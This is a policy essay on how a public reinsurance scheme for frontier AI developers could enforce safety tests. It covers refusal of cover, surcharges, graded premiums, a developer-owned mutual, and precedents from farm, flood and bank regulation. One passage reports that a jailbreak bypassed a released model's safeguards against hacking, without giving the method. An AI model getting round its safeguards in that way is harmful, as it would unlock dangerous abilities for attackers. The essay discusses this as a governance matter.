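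The rules seem to have worked anyway. Erosion on the land they covered fell by about 35 percent between 1982 and 1997, and the wetland farmers drained each year fell from 235,000 acres to 27,000. GAO warns that better equipment and new farming methods also contributed. *Conservation Compliance in the Crop Insurance Era*, by Department of Agriculture researchers Claassen and Bowman (2017), still credits the rules with a significant reduction in erosion. A longer study by the USDA Economic Research Service finds that the rules work where the benefits a farmer could lose exceed the cost of complying.

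It's unclear why so many farmers complied with a threat the government rarely carried out. Few of them may have known the odds, and the department also gave them technical advice and some money for the work. AI developers are more likely to know the odds. With fewer than ten of them in the scheme, each would hear about every waiver, and the 61 percent waiver rate from the 1990s would be just high enough to stop the riskiest developer in the example from complying.

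In 2014 Congress made the subsidies that lower farmers' crop insurance premiums conditional on following conservation rules, the closest American precedent for withholding public insurance support. The terms were lenient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conservation Compliance and U.S. Farm Policy*, farmers new to the erosion rules got five years to comply, and a farmer who breaks the rules loses premium support only for later years, after all appeals have ended. A five-year grace period for AI would span several generations of models.

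### Exclusion that comes too quickly

The US government has also shown that it will restrict access to a leading AI developer's models at short notice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to block Mythos's hacking abilities. Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak that bypassed those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

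Officials believed that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They also saw a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to the privacy association IAPP.

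Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

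Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department often sends such private letters about chip exports, but had never sent one so broad. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them. In its letter, seen by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the department said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, and it reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

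The order seems to have influenced other developers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as proof that a supposedly voluntary programme has become compulsory. The centre, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government knows what a model must do to get approval.

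### Exclusion for other reasons

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how Claude could be used, not over a safety test. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which stops the military from using its products and military contractors from using them on defence work.

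Hegseth's department relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind it "slim". The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld that designation in September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it.

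The Pentagon's supporters make a serious argument, set out by Thayer (2026) for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing by the full court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the company never got the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

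A buyer can reasonably drop a supplier over contract terms. But under a public reinsurance scheme, the government would be a customer of the same developers it insures, and could threaten to refuse them cover to win an unrelated dispute. Using refusal this way would also weaken the incentive to pass the safety test. Suppose the government refuses half of the developers that fail. The riskiest developer in the example then expects to lose $50 million a year by failing, so it spends the $40 million and passes. If the government also refuses one in five developers that pass, passing costs the $40 million plus a one-in-five chance of bearing $67 million a year in losses, or about $53 million altogether, so the developer would do better to fail.

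### High prices meet resistance too

Charging more instead of refusing cover is also politically difficult. By 2012 the federal flood insurance programme owed the Treasury nearly $18 billion, and about one in five policyholders paid a subsidised rate. Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act that July to bring premiums closer to the real risk. Rates for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded properties were to rise by 25 percent a year, and anyone who bought a home with subsidised insurance lost the discount immediately.

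Some buyers faced bills several times higher than the seller's, and owners worried that they could not sell. In March 2014, less than two years after the 2012 act, Congress restored the discount for buyers, ordered refunds and limited the yearly rise for most policyholders to 18 percent. Representative Maxine Waters, one of the two members the act is named after, backed the change. But Congress kept the 25 percent increases for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded properties.

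Congress undid the sudden increases that fell on ordinary households and kept the gradual ones that fell mostly on people who drew less public sympathy. AI developers account for few votes, though they employ many lobbyists. Political pressure can also push prices to zero, as it did when most American banks paid no deposit insurance premium for about ten years. A gradual increase is easier to defend but may be too slow for AI. A premium rising 18 percent a year takes more than eight years to quadruple, and the example starts with a fourfold gap between the least risky and the riskiest developer.

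### Smaller penalties before refusal

A government that can only refuse cover or ignore a failure will often ignore it. Smaller penalties give it something it might actually use.

| Response to a failed test | Yearly cost to the riskiest developer | Who else it may hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, with the findings and a deadline | None | Nobody |
| 60-day correction period, with no cover for new models | Delayed sales | Customers waiting for a new model |
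| Surcharge of $5 million a month until the fault is fixed | $60 million | Customers, if prices rise |
| Retention raised from $0.5 billion to $1 billion | $5 million, or $30–50 million if it insures the difference | Victims, if the developer can't pay the difference |
| Refusal | $100 million | Victims if cover is voluntary, customers if it is compulsory |

*Illustrative figures for the developer that starts with $400 million in expected yearly losses and spends nothing extra on safety.*

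The surcharge looks most useful. If the government would impose it nine times out of ten, it costs the developer an average of $54 million a year, more than the $40 million needed to pass. Refusal is a much larger penalty, but if the government waives it 61 percent of the time, it costs the developer only $39 million on average.

In a voluntary scheme, the surcharge must also be smaller than the value of the cover, or the developer will leave. The middle developer would bear only $50 million a year without cover, so a $60 million surcharge would drive it out. Its surcharge would have to fall between $40 million and $50 million, and a government that doesn't know these amounts exactly could easily set it too high or too low. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem.

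Raising the retention works poorly as a first penalty, because after a disaster it leaves victims more dependent on the developer's own money. It makes more sense when the developer can prove that private insurers will cover the increase.

The nuclear industry has used a penalty that is missing from the table, which is replacing senior managers. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor operators created an institute that inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. Trout recounts that it once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Replacing managers leaves both cover and electricity supply intact, and it penalises the people who decided to cut corners. An AI reinsurer could require a change of management before renewing cover after repeated failures. But the institute's influence depended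 partly on the commission's power to revoke licences, so smaller penalties may need to be backed by the threat of refusing cover.

Farm policy shows that a lenient first step may not be followed up. Inspectors could give farmers a year to fix a problem, but 31 percent of the tracts that got waivers in 2002 did not get the required check in 2003. An AI scheme could make each step automatic. The surcharge would begin if the developer had not passed a new audit by the deadline, and any official who wanted to stop it would have to publish a reason and an end date.

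### Limits on the power to refuse

Published criteria would have made the June dispute easier to settle. If the government had said beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have argued about whether the jailbreak in question met that standard. Some test details must stay secret because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but the government could still publish the standard and show the evidence to the developer and a judge.

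The law should also name the body that decides whether to refuse cover. The farm committees were too close to the people they judged. A defence secretary could be too hostile, since a developer may be resisting the department's own contract demands. An insurance agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be a better choice, particularly if the law barred it from considering a developer's speech or contracts with other departments. It would still have to work with the same few companies every week. The farm inspectors' agency told GAO in 2024 that asking staff to report every potential violation they noticed would damage its relations with farmers.

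A developer should be able to appeal before it loses cover, as farmers can before they lose premium support. Appeals take time, so a developer might file one just to stay covered. The government could collect the surcharge during the appeal, without waiting for a court ruling, and refund it with interest if the developer wins.

Cover for existing models should last until the policy expires, unless the developer lied to get it. In June Anthropic had to switch off two models within hours of receiving an order to do so. Insurance gives a government no reason to act that fast. Cancelling a policy doesn't take a dangerous model offline, and it could leave victims unpaid if a disaster followed. If a model must come offline urgently, the government needs a separate emergency power to order that, with its own rules and quick review by a court.

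## Combining a minimum test with graded premiums

A government can refuse cover to some applicants and charge the rest according to their audit grades. In a research agenda for a federal AI backstop, Trout lists two possible designs. One uses sophisticated risk pricing and requires no extra security, while the other requires security measures and doesn't try to price risk. A hybrid does some of both, so a mistake in one part does less damage.

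### Four hybrids

The most obvious hybrid requires a company to pass a minimum test before it can get coverage, then sets its premium by audit score. The test stops a rich company from paying a higher premium instead of taking basic precautions, and the graded premium gives a company that has passed a reason to keep improving. The design works badly when one audit decides both, because an auditor who generously adds five points to a client's score could get it past the test and also lower its premium. It would be safer to base eligibility on a few direct tests, such as an attempted theft of the model files, and the premium on a broader review by a different team.

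A government that doesn't trust itself to set premiums from audit grades could grade the terms of cover instead. A developer that barely passes might bear the first $1 billion of a loss, and one with excellent results only the first $500 million. Private insurers would then price the difference, at $30 million to $50 million a year if rates are what Trout expects. Under a full graded premium, the riskiest developer could save $300 million. A graded retention is therefore equivalent to a premium slope of 0.1 to 0.17, which is too flat to get any of the three developers to spend more than the gate requires. Grading the limit on public cover would put more money at stake, but partly at victims' expense.

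Where nobody believes that the government would refuse cover, it can use premium bands instead. Developers in the upper bands pay ordinary rates, while those in the bottom band keep their cover but pay a heavy surcharge until they improve. Officials have less reason to excuse a failure, because no victim loses protection. The danger is that developers treat the surcharge as a fee for carelessness. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might gladly pay $60 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its revenue, to stay two months ahead of a rival. The surcharge could double every six months, but at some point it would amount to refusal, and developers would again doubt that the government would impose it.

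The remaining hybrid starts with only the pass-fail test and adds graded premiums later, once there is evidence that grades track risk. This suits a field where measurements are immature. In comments on a proposed framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating whether a model could escape control or speed up its own development, or even for evaluating its cyber and biological capabilities. It expects that developing the methods and building a body of certified assessors will take years. It also warns against enacting the quick parts of a framework, such as overriding state laws, before the slow parts exist. In a reinsurance scheme, the quick part is the promise to pay, and if Congress made that promise before the test was in place, taxpayers would carry the risk in the meantime and get nothing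 in return.

If prices are phased in, the second phase may never happen. Developers that expect poor grades will lobby against it, and officials can always say that the evidence is not ready.

### What a gate adds to the three-developer example

Suppose the law requires all three developers to buy cover, and the government adds the $40 million gate from the earlier example to a graded premium. Each developer then spends $40 million or the amount its premium makes worthwhile, whichever is larger.

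| Premium slope b | Graded premium only | Gate at 40 and graded premium | Gate at 40 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 508 | 515 | 589 |
| 0.8 | 513 | 520 | 589 |
| 0.5 | 569 | 550 | 589 |
| 0.25 | 700 | 589 | 589 |

*Illustrative total cost (extra safety spending plus expected losses), in $ million a year.*

When grades are reliable enough for a steep slope, the minimum test changes only what the least risky developer does. That developer spends $40 million to cut its expected losses by $33 million, which wastes $7 million. At a slope of 0.5, the test also leads the middle developer to spend $40 million, when it would otherwise spend nothing. This cuts its expected losses by $66 million, a net gain of $26 million, so the test saves $19 million overall. At a slope of 0.25, the premium is too flat to change any developer's spending, so the entire $111 million saving comes from the test.

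The gate saves more than it costs when the slope is below about 0.64, but a government has to choose before it knows how good the grades are. Suppose it expects them to justify a slope of 0.8 but fears that only 0.25 will turn out to be right. The gate costs $7 million if 0.8 is right and saves $111 million if 0.25 is right, so it is worth having if the chance of the lower slope is more than about 6 percent.

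The best level for the gate also depends on the slope. At a slope of 0.5, a gate of $40 million is almost exactly right. At 0.25, a gate of $85 million would do better, giving a total of $554 million. At 0.8 or above, this example needs no gate. A reinsurer should therefore set a demanding test while it distrusts its grades, and could relax the test as the grades improve.

### A gate in the wrong place, and grades that reward the wrong thing

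A gate that is too low does little harm if the grades are good. With a $20 million gate, the total is $510 million at a slope of 1, $555 million at 0.5, and $633 million at 0.25. The total is highest at 0.25 because only the low gate then gets developers to spend.

A gate that is too high wastes money at every slope. At $120 million, the total is about $570 million, which is about $60 million more than accurate grades alone could achieve but far less than the $700 million that useless grades would produce. If cover is voluntary, though, a gate this high loses that benefit. The riskiest developer values cover at $100 million a year and the other two value it less, so all three would decline it. None would then have a reason to spend anything extra, and the total would return to $700 million.

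Auditors can give credit for spending that prevents no disasters, and a flatter slope doesn't fix this. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and developers respond as if the grades were accurate, but only some of the spending that improves their grades reduces losses. In the hybrid, the gate still checks for $40 million of real precautions, so the problem affects only spending above that.

| Share of grade-driven spending that reduces losses | Graded premium only | Gate at 40 and graded premium | Gate at 40 only |
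|---|---|---|---|
| All | 513 | 520 | 589 |
| Half | 645 | 583 | 589 |
| None | 863 | 673 | 589 |

*Illustrative total cost in $ million a year, at a premium slope of 0.8.*

If better grades don't reduce losses, a steeply graded premium is worse than a flat one, because developers spend $163 million on improving their scores while expected losses stay at $700 million. The minimum test limits this waste but doesn't eliminate it. A graded premium this steep is worth adding only if at least roughly half of the spending beyond what the test requires reduces expected losses.

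Repeat audits would not catch this error, since every team might give credit for the same useless paperwork, and the slope rule would recommend a steep slope. Until the reinsurer has evidence that the grades are valid, a gentler slope is the cheaper mistake, since worthless grades would waste $29 million above the gate at a slope of 0.5, compared with $83 million at 0.8. The gate must also rest on different evidence from the grades. If both relied on the same paperwork, the hybrid would cost $903 million.

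### How the Federal Reserve replaced pass and fail

American bank supervisors have already replaced a public pass-fail test with a graded charge, and they are still arguing about it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began testing each year how the largest banks would fare in a severe hypothetical recession. Its review of the largest and most complex banks had a quantitative part, which checked whether a bank would still have enough capital, and a qualitative part, which judged how well the bank could work out its own capital needs (Federal Reserve 2019). The Fed could publicly object to a bank's capital plan on either ground, which blocked the dividends and share buybacks in the plan.

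The Fed gave up the qualitative objection first. In 2019 it voted four to one to exempt 13 of that year's 18 banks at once and set January 2021 as the end date for nearly all the rest (RegReport, *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won't use 'qualitative objection'*, 2019). Under the Federal Reserve's (2019) rule, a bank was released after facing a possible objection for four years, if it passed in the fourth. The Fed's reason was that banks had improved their capital planning. They probably had, perhaps partly because of the threat of a public objection. In the June 2019 results, the Federal Reserve (2019) objected to none of the 18 plans but told one bank to fix limited weaknesses.

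The quantitative pass or fail ended in 2020, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve Finalizes “Stress Capital Buffer*. In its place, each bank got a stress capital buffer, an extra amount of capital that depends on its own test result and that it must hold every day. Before then, part of the capital requirement had been a fixed 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

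buffer = the larger of (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5 percent

If the test projects a fall of 3 percentage points and a year of dividends is worth 0.5 points, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.5 percent. If the projected fall is only 1.5 points, the sum is 2 percent, so the floor of 2.5 percent applies. A bank below its requirement faces limits on shareholder payouts and executives' bonuses (American Banker, *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*). This arrangement is close to the AI hybrid that replaces refusal with bands and a surcharge.

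Lael Brainard, the Fed governor who had also voted against the 2019 rule, argued that the change would reduce safety and estimated that it could lower the banks' actual core capital by $120 billion, or 10 percent (RegReport's *Fed sets final rule for ‘stress capital buffer,’ issues 2020 CCAR instructions* (2020) quotes her dissent).

### Complaints about the graded buffer

When the test was pass-fail, a bank well above the line could ignore small changes in its result, but under the buffer every change above the floor affects how much capital it needs. Banks therefore looked more closely at how the Fed calculated the result. Trade groups sued in December 2024 for a say in the test's design. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with many of their complaints. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by one of the groups that sued, quotes her criticism of the test's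 limited transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and lack of a meaningful appeals process.

The projected fall in the banks' capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The Levy Economics Institute argues that banks hadn't become any safer. Their results improved partly because high interest rates raised the income that the test projected for them, while the test largely ignored how the same rates had reduced the value of their older loans and bonds.

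In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the buffers until 2027 so that the public could comment on its models first. The 2026 test went ahead, but its results changed no bank's requirement. Governor Michael Barr dissented from the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) said he had opposed the comment process because he expected it to make the tests stagnate, and that this was now happening.

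The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest stress test results. Bao Yilong of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn wrote that the Fed expects this to make requirements about 50 percent less volatile without materially changing their overall level.

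Barr cast the only dissenting vote. In a 2025 speech summarised in FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he compared full disclosure of the models to handing out the test in advance. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned of "an ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". Banking Dive reported that he would rather separate the stress test from capital requirements so that supervisors could keep changing the test.

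### What an AI reinsurer could copy

The averaging rule makes prices more stable but less current. Each year, the new average differs from the old one by half the gap between the latest result and the one from two years earlier. If results only fluctuated around a fixed level, that gap would typically be no larger than the gap between consecutive years, so averaging would halve the yearly changes, which matches the Fed's estimate. But when risk is rising, the average lags behind it. Pool Re's smoothing of price changes would cause the same problem in AI. Averaging several audits from the same month would reduce noise without the delay, but it would cost more.

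A freeze like the Fed's would also do more harm in AI than in banking. Banks change slowly, so a year-old buffer is still roughly right for most of them, but a year-old AI grade may describe models the developer no longer uses. A statute could let developers challenge the grading method in court while the reinsurer kept updating grades under the existing method and refunded any overcharge later.

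The limits on bonuses are worth copying for a developer that falls below the standard because, like replacing senior managers, they don't reduce victims' cover. Most AI developers pay no dividends, so limits on executives' bonuses and share sales would have more effect than limits on payouts to shareholders. The four-year rule could also be adapted. Because models change every few months, a developer might earn lighter testing by passing for several generations of models in a row rather than for a set number of years.

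The Fed has a large advantage over an AI reinsurer. Lenders have decades of records on how loans perform in recessions, and the stress test only has to estimate how much a bank would lose in a recession that the Fed describes. An AI grade has to reflect how likely the disaster is. If the Fed's results still drifted for reasons unrelated to safety, AI grades probably would too.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

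The grades could come from outside the government. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published in September, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that the leading AI companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research, with the companies' own money at risk. They argue that liability law is a poor substitute because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without experts investigating what went wrong.

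A mutual could fill the industry layer between a developer's retention and the public layer. If eight equal members shared a $20 billion loss, each would pay $2.5 billion for a disaster that one of them caused, so they would have a strong reason to inspect the weakest member closely. An outside auditor has no such stake. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) makes the same point about liability insurance in general, where insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

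In a January article, Trout described a possible nonprofit mutual that would set premiums by each company's risk and level of activity, with no single member controlling its board. If the companies refused to form one, the government could require catastrophe cover and push insurers to offer it through a joint-underwriting company, a pool for risks that no insurer will cover alone. Trout expects this to bring higher premiums and more hostile relations, which gives the companies a reason to choose the mutual.

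The mutual would inspect less than the public should want because it would bear only part of the losses. The disaster that costs the public layer $40 billion would also exhaust the $20 billion industry layer below it. Inspections that cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save the mutual an average of $20 million a year and the government $40 million. The mutual would refuse to spend $30 million a year on them, although they would save $60 million in total. The government could correct this by paying two-thirds of the inspection costs.

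Mutuals have good but inexact precedents. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and American reactor owners have their own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which pays for damage at their sites. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint-underwriting company, handles claims from the public, which are closer to what an AI disaster would produce. Shipowners' mutuals are a better match because they have covered third-party claims for about 170 years.

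Reactor owners also mostly sold electricity in different places, while AI developers compete for the same customers. A member could use an inspection to learn a rival's plans, or argue for a safety rule that would delay a rival's release. Members could also all agree to go easy on one another. The mutual should employ its own inspectors and share their findings only with the government. It would also have to charge each member according to its grade, because a single price for the whole mutual would hide the differences between grades.

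Antitrust law is the largest legal worry, because developers that agree on when to release models could look like a cartel. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but Trout notes that it doesn't protect an overt boycott, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a company. Since a minimum test excludes companies, it would be sensible for the government to run the test under a statute, with published criteria and appeals, and for the mutual to set graded premiums for those that pass. Even then, a court might decide that a condition about release dates had little to do with insurance.

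Other proposals would get developers to watch one another without a mutual:

- Lawfare describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's supervised self-regulatory body. It would have legal authority to make rules, but members would not pay for one another's disasters.
- Another Lawfare article would make the leading developers jointly liable for whatever damage one of them could not afford to pay. They would have a financial reason to monitor one another, but no shared inspectors unless they set up something like a mutual anyway.

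The mutual's three proponents, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, all have ties to the insurer AIUC. Their earlier opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, disclosed that Kvist is its chief executive and Dattani a co-founder. Trout is a research fellow there. A mutual that enforced standards might buy AIUC's services, though it might also take business from private insurers. The argument about members' money doesn't depend on who makes it, but a government should open the choice of standard and inspectors to competition.

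### When the slope should rise, and when it should fall

The rules for a phased scheme need to set out in advance what evidence would change the price. Based on the example, the schedule should probably skip the small first step that officials would find most comfortable. With a gate at $40 million, the riskiest developer has a remaining expected loss of $268 million, so it spends more only if the slope is above 100 ÷ 268, or about 0.37. A slope of 0.25 would raise its premium without changing its behaviour. The middle developer responds only above about 0.75. The slope could therefore go from zero to 0.5 and then to 0.8.

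| Stage | Premium slope | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, about two years | 0; developers pay by exposure, and the reinsurer keeps their grades confidential | Two teams grade every developer at the same time. Audit errors vary no more than real differences in risk. Most teams find planted weaknesses. |
| Middle, at least four years | 0.5 | Grades fixed in advance predict precursors better than an equal rate for everyone, through at least two generations of models. Error variance falls to a quarter of the true variance. |
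| Mature | 0.8 | The same checks continue every year. |

*Illustrative schedule, with a gate throughout.*

With so few developers, estimates of audit error will be rough, and the reinsurer should use the pessimistic end of the range. It could also raise the slope for one kind of risk at a time. Hired teams can try to steal model files every few months, so a steep slope may be justified for theft grades years before it is for grades of release decisions. In the example, a gate nearer $85 million would work better during the opening stage than one at $40 million. If the government kept it there after that, the extra cost would be about $4 million a year at a slope of 0.5 and $19 million at 0.8.

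The reinsurer should quickly go back a stage and lower the slope if repeat audits start to disagree, developers drop controls soon after their audits, or forecasts of precursors fail two years in a row. If a model has abilities that the audit was not designed to examine, the reinsurer should do the same for the affected risks until auditors have new tests.

A single serious incident at a well-graded developer is weaker evidence against the grades than it will seem at the time. Suppose half the developers have good grades, and officials are 80 percent confident that those developers have half the risk of the others and 20 percent confident that the grades mean nothing. If the grades work, a third of incidents will still happen at well-graded developers, compared with half if they don't. One such incident should therefore lower the officials' confidence in the grades from 80 percent to about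 73 percent, and three in a row should lower it to about 54 percent. An incident should trigger an investigation into whether the audit had looked at the control that failed, because that could reveal much more than the number of incidents.

Developers with bad grades gain whenever the slope falls, so they have a reason to dispute audits and attack the method. To reduce this incentive, the government could tighten the gate each time it lowered the slope. In the example, lowering the slope from 0.8 back to 0.25 with the gate still at $40 million raises the total cost from $520 million to $589 million, but raising the gate to $85 million as well limits the total to $554 million. The riskiest developer would then have to spend $85 million to keep its cover, which is less than the $116 million it spent at the steeper slope but more than twice the old gate's $40 million.

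The law should also set a date, perhaps the end of the second year, by which the reinsurer must publish its evidence on the grades and either start basing premiums on them or explain publicly why it will not.
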